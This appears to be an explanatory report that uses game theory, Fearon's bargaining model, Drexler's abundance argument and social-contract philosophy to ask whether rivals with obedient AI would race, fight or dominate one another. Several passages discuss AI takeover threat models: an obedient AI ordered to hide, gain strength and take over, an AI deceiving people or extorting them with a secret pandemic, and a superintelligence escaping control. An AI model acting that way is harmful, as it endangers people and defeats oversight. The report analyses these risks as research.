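# Whether competition among actors empowered by AI could lead to catastrophic races

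## The question, the actors and the terms

In an AI race, each side speeds up its work on artificial intelligence, or arms itself with it, because the others may do the same, even if all of them would prefer that none did. Most writing on such races is about building the technology. A less familiar question is what happens afterwards, when many people, companies and states have powerful AI that does what they ask. They might trade and otherwise leave one another alone, or they might start a new race for power over each other, which could end in catastrophe.

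Suppose that two large states and three companies each run AI systems that can design weapons, break into computer networks, manage factories and plan campaigns, and that all of these systems obey their owners. The five are roughly level until one company finds a way to have its systems build better successors. Its lead grows from a few weeks to several months and keeps growing. The company has threatened nobody, but the other four must decide whether to keep trading with it, copy its methods, combine against it or attack while an attack might still succeed. The company can guess what they are discussing and must decide how to respond.

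### Two answers

On what may be called the bargaining view, self-interest keeps everyone in this case safe and free. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so even a strong party usually does better by making a deal. Thompson (2025) models a similar idea, with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as the strong party. It has no goodwill towards people, but it still doesn't take everything. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition limits what each can extract from them. If a single superintelligence has them trapped, it has a stake in what they produce and behaves like an autocrat who wants a prosperous country to tax. If it has no long-term stake, people can withhold their future output, which makes trading on credit more profitable than theft. The reasoning requires only that the strong party be selfish, so it could also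 apply to a company or a state. Thompson also finds that the weak fare worse in each of these cases than in the one before, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from the model.

The racing view assumes the same selfishness but predicts a struggle for domination. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd imagines obedient AI spreading to more and more people, with each system able to improve itself. Sooner or later somebody orders a system to hide, gain strength and take over, and Herd thinks the first to act without restraint probably wins. Everyone else can reason the same way, so each has a motive to move early. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* applies similar logic to a world with several nuclear-armed militaries, where an actor that expects another to become capable of taking over the world has an interest in destroying that rival first. The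 best evidence against Herd's scenario, which he raises himself, is that nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has survived their standoff so far. He thinks a handful of governments with obedient superintelligence might survive as well, though not indefinitely unless the AIs invent forms of coordination that no human has thought of.

The disagreement is therefore about what a selfish actor still gains from restraint once the gap between it and the others is wide, not about whether the actors are kind.

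### The actors and their obedient machines

An AI-empowered actor is a person, company, group or state whose power comes largely from AI systems that carry out its wishes. An AI developer is a company or state that builds the most capable AI systems. An army that runs its drones on a licensed model is an AI-empowered actor but not an AI developer. Many developers are also AI-empowered actors, because they use what they build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) draws attention to the gap between the capabilities that AI firms release and those they keep, often privately, for internal use. A company that keeps its best model to itself has a power that its customers lack. The paper itself is about the better-known worry that competing developers will advance capabilities faster than safety, which concerns how AI systems are built. How actors treat one another once they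 have those systems is a separate question, even when the same company is involved in both.

Assuming intent alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what its operator wants, separates the dangers of competition from those of AI pursuing its own aims. An AI with its own aims could cause disaster even in a world with one developer and no rivals, so without this assumption nobody could tell how much of the harm came from rivalry. If AI does what its operators want, whatever goes wrong must come from the incentives of the people giving the orders.

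*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger in its own right, and rejects the common idea that everything depends on alignment. The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* describes many people with incompatible goals and many obedient AIs pursuing those goals with superhuman skill. People who get such AIs early would also have advantages that are likely to compound.

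### Being left alone and being free

Whether the bargaining view promises freedom depends on what freedom is. A common liberal answer is non-interference, which means people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they do. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party, have a stricter standard called non-domination. They hold that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.

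The best-known modern defender of this idea is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes it from the Roman word *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a master has every legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases, but he means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to accept. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit describes a master so gullible that the slave can outwit him and do almost anything he likes. To the Romans, the slave was still unfree because he had a master.

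The leading company in the opening case could stand in the same relation to a small country if it could shut down the country's power grid, banks and air defences at will, even if it never did. The country would still elect its parliament, set its own taxes and sell its goods at fair prices. But its ministers would read every bill with the company's likely reaction in mind, and the arrangement would last only as long as the company's current management stayed in place and did not change its mind. The country would not be free in Pettit's sense, even though nobody interfered with it. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds a milder version of this relation already in place, in which the firms that develop and deploy AI for healthcare and public administration hold power over the people affected, who have little means of contesting the firms' decisions.

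Pettit's definition of domination has a known difficulty. In his early formulation, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* tests this on street crime. If the capacity is enough, the definition is far too broad, since almost anyone could mug almost anyone. But if only an actual mugging counts, the account no longer differs from the view of freedom as non-interference.

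In the rest of this report, an actor is dominated if another has the power to interfere with it at will, whether or not the other uses that power. The words "at will" are needed because every actor with strong AI will be able to hurt the others somehow, and without them every such actor would count as dominating the rest. A state that would suffer ruinous retaliation for an attack is able to attack, but not at will. Two rivals who can punish each other in this way are therefore dangerous to one another, but neither dominates the other.

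### Decisive advantage and the ways a race can end

A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, would end such a balance. The size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since it could require safety from every existing or future attack.

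People disagree about whether AI could carry anyone over that bar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that believers expect sufficiently advanced AI to yield new weapons of mass destruction, along with cyberattacks that might completely disable a rival's means of retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives reasons for doubt: the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, and a set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that the advantage depends on the distance between the rivals. Very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a competitor with today's systems but none over a competitor slightly behind. So a lead of several months, like the company's in the opening case, could matter a great deal or very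 little, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time.

The two conceptions of freedom differ on when the harm occurs. If freedom is non-domination, everyone else loses it on the day the leader acquires a decisive advantage, even before the leader has given any orders, whereas if freedom is non-interference, nobody has lost it at that point.

A race is catastrophic if it ends in mass destruction, loss of control over AI, or lasting domination of most people by a few. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe closely related dangers in a contest between the United States and China. They expect a race to make war more likely, partly because automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war, each believing it had a good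 chance of winning. Even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack. Another danger is that the rival wins. A decisive advantage would turn a world of states with no ruler above them into a hierarchy, and people outside the winning state would face the same kind of problem whichever country won. Finally, a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy.

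The assumption that the machines obey sets this last danger aside for now. Destruction or domination can still result from orders that the machines carry out perfectly.

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Both going to the same shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium can also be bad for every actor.

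*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organization RAND, models a race between two states. Each state chooses to hold to a baseline pace or to accelerate. The one that comes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for shared dangers such as war between great powers, new weapons in the wrong hands or AI out of control.

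This example uses the illustrative values *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = ¼ and *c* = 1. If neither state races, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. If only one races, it expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − 1 = 7, and the other expects ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 − 1 = 3. If both race, each expects 6 − 1 = 5. In the table, the first number in each cell is State 1's expected payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
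|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

State 1 does better by racing whether State 2 holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race.

Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave the rest alone.

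| Assurance game (*c* = 3) | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A state facing a restrained rival now prefers restraint (6 against 5). A state facing a racing rival still prefers to race (3 against 1), because it bears the shared cost either way and holding back only lowers its chance of the prize. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each state lacks assurance that the other will hold back. In general, racing against a restrained rival raises a state's expected prize by (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), an increase of 2 in both tables. If *c* is smaller than this increase, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is larger, they face an assurance game.

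Several writers hold that the race to build superintelligence belongs in the second table. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that if losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a 10 per cent chance of losing control is enough to put the race in that table. The model of Roussel and colleagues has a further region beyond the assurance game, in which each state holds back even if its rival races. Suppose two states are evenly matched, there is little uncertainty about the technology, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, both states race if catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times they are in an assurance game, and above that they are in the further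 region.

These results do not carry over directly to actors who already have obedient AI. Most of the shared harm in the results comes from the risk of losing control of AI, which obedience removes. *c* then includes only the harm from war and the use of new weapons. That may be harmful enough to keep the actors in an assurance game, but this has to be shown separately.

In a hopeful reply to Herd, one reader argued that every actor in his scenario would have superhuman advisers, who would surely warn that a fight for supremacy was likely to end in disaster. Whether such a warning would help depends on which table applies. In an assurance game it could help a great deal, since each side wants to hold back and needs only good reason to believe that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, an adviser who understood the table perfectly would recommend racing. Repeated play can change that advice,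 because a player who races today can expect punishment tomorrow. But Herd has in mind a dilemma played once, and after one actor has taken over the world, nobody is able to punish it. The adviser would have to find a way to change the payoffs, for instance by making a promise that neither side could later break.

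## Why rational rivals can usually find a bargain better than fighting

The states in those two tables can only race or hold back. Real rivals can also make each other offers, and a good offer may leave both better off than a contest would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) worked out when such an offer exists. He starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources on both sides, whoever wins, so both would have done better to agree on the same result in advance. Even an attacker that expected to gain from war could have demanded that gain and kept its army intact. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to include why they failed to find a deal.

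### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as territory, a market or a stock of AI chips. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*. Whoever wins, the fighting itself leaves A worse off by *a* and B worse off by *b*.

A's expected result from fighting is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a*, or *p* − *a*, so A prefers any larger share to a fight. B expects 1 − *p* − *b* from fighting, so B prefers peace as long as A's share is below *p* + *b*. Because *a* and *b* are both positive, *p* − *a* is always smaller than *p* + *b*, and both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between those two numbers to fighting. These divisions form the bargaining range, and its width, *a* + *b*, is the total the two sides save by not fighting.

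Suppose the sides are evenly matched, so that *p* = 0.5, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each then expects 0.4 from a fight. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting, and an even split leaves each with 0.5.

The result depends on three assumptions, all of which Fearon considers mild. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half (Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception). The good must also be divisible. Rivals can often share even a good that looks indivisible, by paying for it or drawing lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The chips, energy and revenue that AI-empowered actors compete for are easy to divide,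 but supremacy is not, because only one actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could in principle draw lots for supremacy too, but the loser would then need some reason to honour the draw.

Fearon finds two main explanations for war between rational opponents. One is that each side has private information it has reason to hide or distort. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. He accepts that disputes over indivisible goods are a third logically possible explanation but doubts that they account for many wars.

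### Peace on the stronger side's terms

If both costs stay at 0.1 but A's chance of winning rises to 0.95, A expects 0.85 from a fight and will accept no less. B expects 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so fighting is worse for B than surrendering everything. The upper end of the range, *p* + *b*, is 1.05, which is more than the whole good. A will therefore get at least 0.85, and may get everything, without a fight.

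Where the deal falls within the range depends on the two sides' bargaining power. In one version of Fearon's model, A seizes as much as it likes and B must either accept the loss or fight. If A knows B's costs, it takes the most that B will tolerate, which is 0.6 when the sides are evenly matched and everything when A's chance of winning is 0.95. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the basic logic with two imaginary countries. Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, so both do better if Weakville hands over 80 per cent of the expected spoils without a war.

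The weaker side does slightly better if the cost of war is a fraction of the good. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses this version in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where fighting destroys part of the good and the winner keeps the rest. If a fifth would be lost and A's chance of winning is 0.95, B expects 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 from fighting, so B can hold out for 4 per cent of the good. But that share shrinks as B's chance of winning falls. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power widens, which leaves a much stronger side little reason to bargain.

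Fearon's argument therefore gives much more reason to expect peace than freedom. The two sides may be bargaining over the weaker side's independence. The leading company in the opening case could demand that a small country stop training its own models, run its ministries on the company's systems and let the company keep the ability to switch those systems off. A country with a 5 per cent chance of winning a fight may do better by agreeing. That would avoid any deaths, but the company would then dominate the country. Many liberals would also consider the country less free, because they count the threat itself as interference. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that expects AI to make lasting bargains possible between rival powers, acknowledges this danger. It warns that if the AIs are loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everyone else and make the arrangement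 permanent.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposed giving AI agents with goals of their own some legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. In an online exchange in December 2024, Steven Byrnes objected that a competent agent will look for deceptive strategies whenever it wants something that others don't want it to have. Matthew Barnett replied, citing Fearon, that rational agents fight because bargaining and coordination fail, not merely because their values differ. People also want different things, and they mostly live together in peace. An AI about as capable as a person that cared only about making paperclips would get more of them through lawful trade than through theft, which might lead the authorities to deactivate it.

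If the bargaining argument holds for an AI that wants only paperclips, it should also hold for companies and states whose AI obeys them. But the paperclip AI in the example behaves well because the police and courts are stronger than it is. Fearon's theory is about states, which have no such authority above them, and the most powerful AI-empowered actors may not have one either.

Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that would profit from secretly releasing a pandemic. Both sides would prefer a deal in which people pay the AI not to do it, but that is extortion, and five minutes later the same AI or another could demand far more. As people became less able to resist, the best deal they could get might be a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides would still prefer to a war. Byrnes concludes that Fearon's argument doesn't apply here. It does apply to open extortion,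 but the outcome is as bleak as Byrnes fears, because it is the 0.95 case taken further. His stronger point is about secrecy. An AI that could profit from a hidden attack may be unable to threaten one openly, in which case the two sides never start negotiating.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Private information can prevent a bargain even between equals. In another of Fearon's examples, two players can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both know that the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. More generally, no bargain satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. For example,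 if fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize and both put their chances at 0.65, there is no deal that both would accept.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, however, because the rivals could share what they know. Two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chances, and sharing it would let them avoid the losses of a fight. But each side also wants a good deal, so it has reasons to exaggerate some strengths and hide others. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known this, it might have made the concessions over Korea and Manchuria that it kept refusing. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese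 boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

A rival's willingness to fight is just as easy to misjudge. Suppose A knows that the odds are even and that its own losses from fighting would be 0.1, but not whether B's would be 0.1 or 0.3. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept either way, or 0.8, which B will accept only if its losses would be 0.3. If B refuses, they fight and A expects to get 0.4. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's losses would be 0.3, demanding 0.8 gives A an expected 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, compared with 0.6 from the smaller demand. If A is rational, it therefore demands 0.8 and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

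B can't remove this danger by announcing that it will fight, because a B with high costs would announce the same thing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. To make a threat credible, B has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, which itself risks war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance helps decide which disputes end in fighting. In the example above, whether the bold demand leads to war depends on whether B's costs happen to be high or low.

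### Whether AI makes strength easier to verify

Satellites can give a fair estimate of how much computing power a country's data centres hold. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running there or what the resulting systems can do. Spies inside the leading project could provide some of this information. Goldstein adds that even the available measurements are little help in predicting how a war would go. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there are no past wars between AI and humanity to learn from, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of their tests. Two human rivals with AI-run forces would face most of the same difficulties, and might not even know their own strength. Goldstein suspects that bluffing has a larger effect than usual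 when everyone is already this uncertain.

AI could also make it easier for rivals to be honest with each other. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, AI systems that would impartially monitor whether parties keep their agreements, and tools that would let rivals check each other for specific threats while tightly controlling what else they share.

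The essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. In one of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton builds on Fearon's list of causes and asks which of them very capable AIs could remove. For example, two AGIs might exchange copies of themselves for inspection. The copies could examine each other's secrets and send back only what the bargain required, so neither AGI would have to expose a weakness.

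Actors sometimes reveal private information simply because they can prove it. The strongest actor gains by proving its strength. Rivals will then assume that anyone who stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest also gains by proving its strength, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when the proof also reveals something an enemy could use, a problem Japan faced in 1904. An AI that could prove how strong its owner was without revealing why would remove that obstacle.

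Clifton still sees several ways in which capable AIs could end up fighting. They may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival's systems. An actor that stops to build more transparent systems may fall dangerously far behind. And actors may be able to learn how hard a complex opponent would fight only by running expensive simulations of it. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model doesn't reveal how it will behave, and that every method of verification must itself be verified. But it argues that rivals need only enough verification to make a deal better than the alternative, and that they could get more by training a successor system together or keeping one in joint custody. One reader objected that, as the stakes rise, fear of losing may become intolerable and the rivals may fight before any such deal is ready. The essay acknowledges that the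 deals could take a long time to construct and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

These proposals also work better for AIs with their own goals than for obedient ones. A rival could inspect a copy of an obedient AI to learn what it can do, but the owner, who can't be copied and inspected, decides whether to fight. AI-empowered actors may therefore get better at proving their strength than their intentions, unless AI also greatly improves lie detection, a possibility that *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* raises. The same post warns that openness can backfire, because a state may become more afraid when it learns how far its rival has advanced.

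Even complete openness would not guarantee a deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) assumes that two AIs, Alice and Bob, have no private information and can make binding commitments that the other can check. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent of a resource and Bob to demanding 70 per cent, they can no longer agree, however well they understand each other. Each may have committed early in the hope that the other would give way. An AI could instead adopt a conditional rule that bases its demand on the rule its rival has chosen. Until it can do that, it may prefer not to learn what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. The rival may be avoiding that information for the same reason.

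### Whether abundance makes fighting pointless

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a different reason to expect peace. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argues that AI could expand the world's resources so much that fighting over their division would stop making sense. The title alludes to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

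If two actors each hold half of a pie of size 1, the pie grows by 50 per cent, and one actor takes 90 per cent of the total, the other is left with 0.15. That is much less than the 0.5 it started with, so it has a strong reason to resist. If the pie instead grows a thousandfold and one actor takes 90 per cent, the other still has 100, or 200 times what it started with. The greedy actor also gains little by taking more than an even share. Drexler measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, going from 0.5 to an even share of 500 is worth about ten doublings, and an actor that tries to take 900 risks those ten to gain less than one more.

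But a larger pie is also a larger prize for the winner of a war. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides could gain from it. So if actors value resources in proportion to their quantity, growth widens the bargaining range only if the damage from war grows faster than the pie. If the pie grows to 1,000 and a war would still cost each side only 0.1, the range for evenly matched rivals shrinks from 40–60 per cent to 49.99–50.01 per cent. A deal still exists, but even slight overconfidence could stop the rivals from reaching it. If a war would instead cost each side a tenth of the new pie, the range is as wide as before.

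Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that extra resources matter less the more an actor already has. The table shows what share of the new pie A could receive in a peaceful deal. In each case, the loser of a fight would keep 0.5, which is half of the old pie, and the winner would take the rest.

| How actors value resources, and the cost of war | Level rivals (*p* = 0.5) | A much stronger (*p* = 0.95) |
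|---|---|---|
| In proportion to quantity; war costs each side 0.1 | 49.99% to 50.01% | about 95% |
| In proportion to quantity; war costs each side 100 | 40% to 60% | 85% to 100% |
| By the logarithm; war has no further cost | 2% to 98% | 68% to 99.9% |

In the last row, equally matched rivals would accept almost any division. An actor with logarithmic preferences values an even gamble between 0.5 and 999.5 the same as a certain 22, so any share above 22 is better than fighting. Between equals with such preferences, Drexler is right that abundance makes war look absurd. When A is much stronger, however, abundance lets A secure peace by offering B a smaller share of the total. B would settle for about 0.7 out of 1,000, which is more than B had before the expansion but leaves A with almost everything.

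Whether the last row describes real actors depends on what they want. People who want comfort and health get less and less from extra resources. A state that wants to be safe from every rival, or a movement that wants its ideology to shape as much of the future as possible, may keep wanting more. The written version of Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (August 2024) concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". It also claims that unequal actors can all be secure, because defence can be made stable even when one side has far more resources, but it leaves the argument for this to further work. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, because if A could later use its extra wealth to take B's share, B would have to care how large A's share was.

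Drexler also assumes that the actors see the whole expansion coming and make, in effect, a single decision about it, and he stresses that a series of small decisions is different. If AI enlarged the pie by half at a time, the rivals would repeatedly face the 50 per cent case, in which a 90 per cent grab leaves the other side poorer than before. Multiplying the pie a thousandfold would take about seventeen such steps, and at each one a rival could fear losing what it already had.

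## What protects the weak when the strong no longer need them

The weak can deter an attack only if they can harm the attacker, but their usefulness may also keep them free. A strong actor that needs other people to grow its food, staff its factories, fill its armies and pay its taxes has reason to treat them well, even if they could never beat it in a fight. Philosophers developed versions of this idea, and recognized its limits, long before AI.

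### Equality, usefulness and justice

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asks how people would live without government. His chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* argues that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. This equality lets two people hope to get the same thing, and they become enemies if they cannot both have it. Each also has reason to act first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. The safest course is to master as many people as possible until no remaining power could endanger them. Everyone therefore lives at risk of a violent death, and fear of death comes first in Hobbes's list of the passions that incline people to peace.

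Hobbes doesn't discuss an actor that nobody can kill, but his reasoning implies that it would have little motive to make peace on equal terms, because it would have nothing left to fear. AI could bring an actor to that position by closing both of the routes that Hobbes leaves to the weak, secret plots and alliances. A plot against a ruler usually needs a guard, a cook or a general willing to betray him, and machines that obey only their owner can't be recruited. Alliances work for longer, but they also fail once one actor is strong enough. If power simply adds up, the other four actors in the opening case can together outmatch the leading company when it holds 30 per cent of the total, but not when it holds 55 per cent.

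Hobbes also observes that kings face each other like gladiators, with their guns pointed across the frontier. He says their subjects still escape the misery of life without government, because the kings uphold their subjects' industry. A ruler whose wealth came from machines would have less reason to do that.

A century later, David Hume argued in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* that justice, by which he mostly meant respect for property, exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everyone with everything, nobody would bother to claim property, and after a shipwreck people don't blame a survivor for seizing what he needs to stay alive. Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thinks people ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures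 could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Taking from them would never cause the strong any trouble, so rules against it would serve no purpose.

These creatures are in the same position as the Roman slave with a kind master. They may live well, but only compassion protects them, and one of Hume's examples gives little reason to rely on it. Europeans, he writes, thought themselves so superior to the "Indians" that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His remarks on women are more hopeful. He says that men acting together are physically strong enough to keep women in slavery, and in many nations do, but that women can commonly "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. Personal ties to the strong can therefore give the weak some protection that they couldn't secure by force.

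*Hume on Resentment* stresses that, for Hume, true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions that create duties of justice. Hume expects those conventions to cover more people as separate societies find it more useful to deal with each other. By the same logic, they could come to cover fewer if the strong no longer found it useful to deal with the weak.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* outlines his theory. Cooperation usually creates a prisoner's dilemma, but people who dispose themselves to keep agreements with others who do the same escape it and do better than cheats. Moral rules are the terms such people would agree on if they bargained. In Gauthier's original version, bargainers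 compare what they give up with the most they could have hoped for, and the reasonable deal minimizes the largest of these relative concessions.

Gauthier's theory is generous to the weaker party, provided that there is a gain to divide. Suppose two people can produce 10 more by cooperating than by working apart. Each could at best hope for all 10. A split of 7 and 3 would make one of them concede 70 per cent of that, while an even split makes each concede 50 per cent, so they split the gain evenly even if one is far richer. Gauthier also bars people from bargaining with what they gained by making others worse off. But if the weaker person's help adds only 0.1, each gets 0.05, and if it adds nothing, the theory gives the stronger person no reason to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians hold it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals.

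Philosophers have tried to fix this problem, mainly for the sake of disabled people and animals. Lawrence Becker proposes a form of insurance in which everybody contributes to the care of anyone who comes to need it. Five AI-empowered actors might agree to something similar while each still feared ending up the weakest, but an actor that could already see it would win would have little reason to join. Andrew Cohen suggests that the weak could gain protection through somebody else's contract. For example, Bob might refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees to respect his dog. A large state could likewise refuse to trade with an AI company that mistreats a small country. This would protect the small country only as long as the large state cared about it and the company wanted something from the large state.

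Gauthier leaves the weak one hope that Hobbes and Hume don't. Someone who can't hurt the strong may still be worth cooperating with, and a standard result in economics seems to guarantee that everyone is worth cooperating with.

### What trade guarantees

The result concerns comparative advantage. Suppose that Ada is better than Ben at both of the things they make.

| | Loaves in a day | Shirts in a day | What one shirt costs in baking |
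|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 50 | 2 loaves |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 5 loaves |

Ada sews 25 times as fast as Ben but bakes only 10 times as fast, so she gives up fewer loaves for each shirt than he does. Both benefit if they trade at any rate between 2 and 5 loaves a shirt. At 3 loaves a shirt, Ben can spend the day baking 10 loaves, trade 6 of them for 2 shirts and keep 4. If he had sewn the shirts himself, he would have had no time to bake. Ada gives up baking 4 loaves to sew his shirts and receives 6, which leaves her 2 loaves better off. Economists say Ben has a comparative advantage in baking. Ada could become a thousand times more productive and still gain from trading with him, as long as her time was limited and she gave up fewer loaves for each shirt than he did.

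Comparative advantage shows only that people do better by trading than by not trading. It doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum income, though many people find it reassuring about AI. Suppose Ben owns no oven or land and lives by drafting contracts. He can draft 10 a day and needs 6 loaves of bread a day to live. Nobody will pay him more for a contract than an AI system charges. When the AI's price is one loaf, he can earn up to 10 loaves a day. When it falls to 0.3 of a loaf, he can earn at most 3. His clients still gain from hiring him, and he still earns more by working than by sitting idle, but not enough to live on.

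Ben would be safe if AI made bread cheaper as fast as it did contracts, but bread takes land and energy, and data centres and automated factories may be bidding for both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an economy in which total output grows while AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many can't afford necessities. It calls this absolute disempowerment. In the milder, relative form, people stay comfortable through investments or public payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. Ben may also produce less. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that people who expect to lose to machines will put less effort into learning skills and will have fewer successful people to learn from.

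The strong may also value the property of the weak more than their work. If Ben has a field where he can grow enough wheat for 10 loaves a day, and Ada's machines could grow enough for 100, the field is worth 100 loaves a day to Ada, while trade with Ben was worth only 2. According to the forum post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, it seems at first glance that a powerful creature will take someone's property if the property is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the owner might produce with it.

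Ada could rent the field instead. If the law protected his ownership, Ben might charge 50 loaves a day and never work again. Without that protection, Ada has no reason to offer more than it would cost her to seize the field and hold it. If that cost is 3 loaves a day, she would pay at most 3 in rent, but Ben needs 6 to live.

### Workers, soldiers and taxpayers

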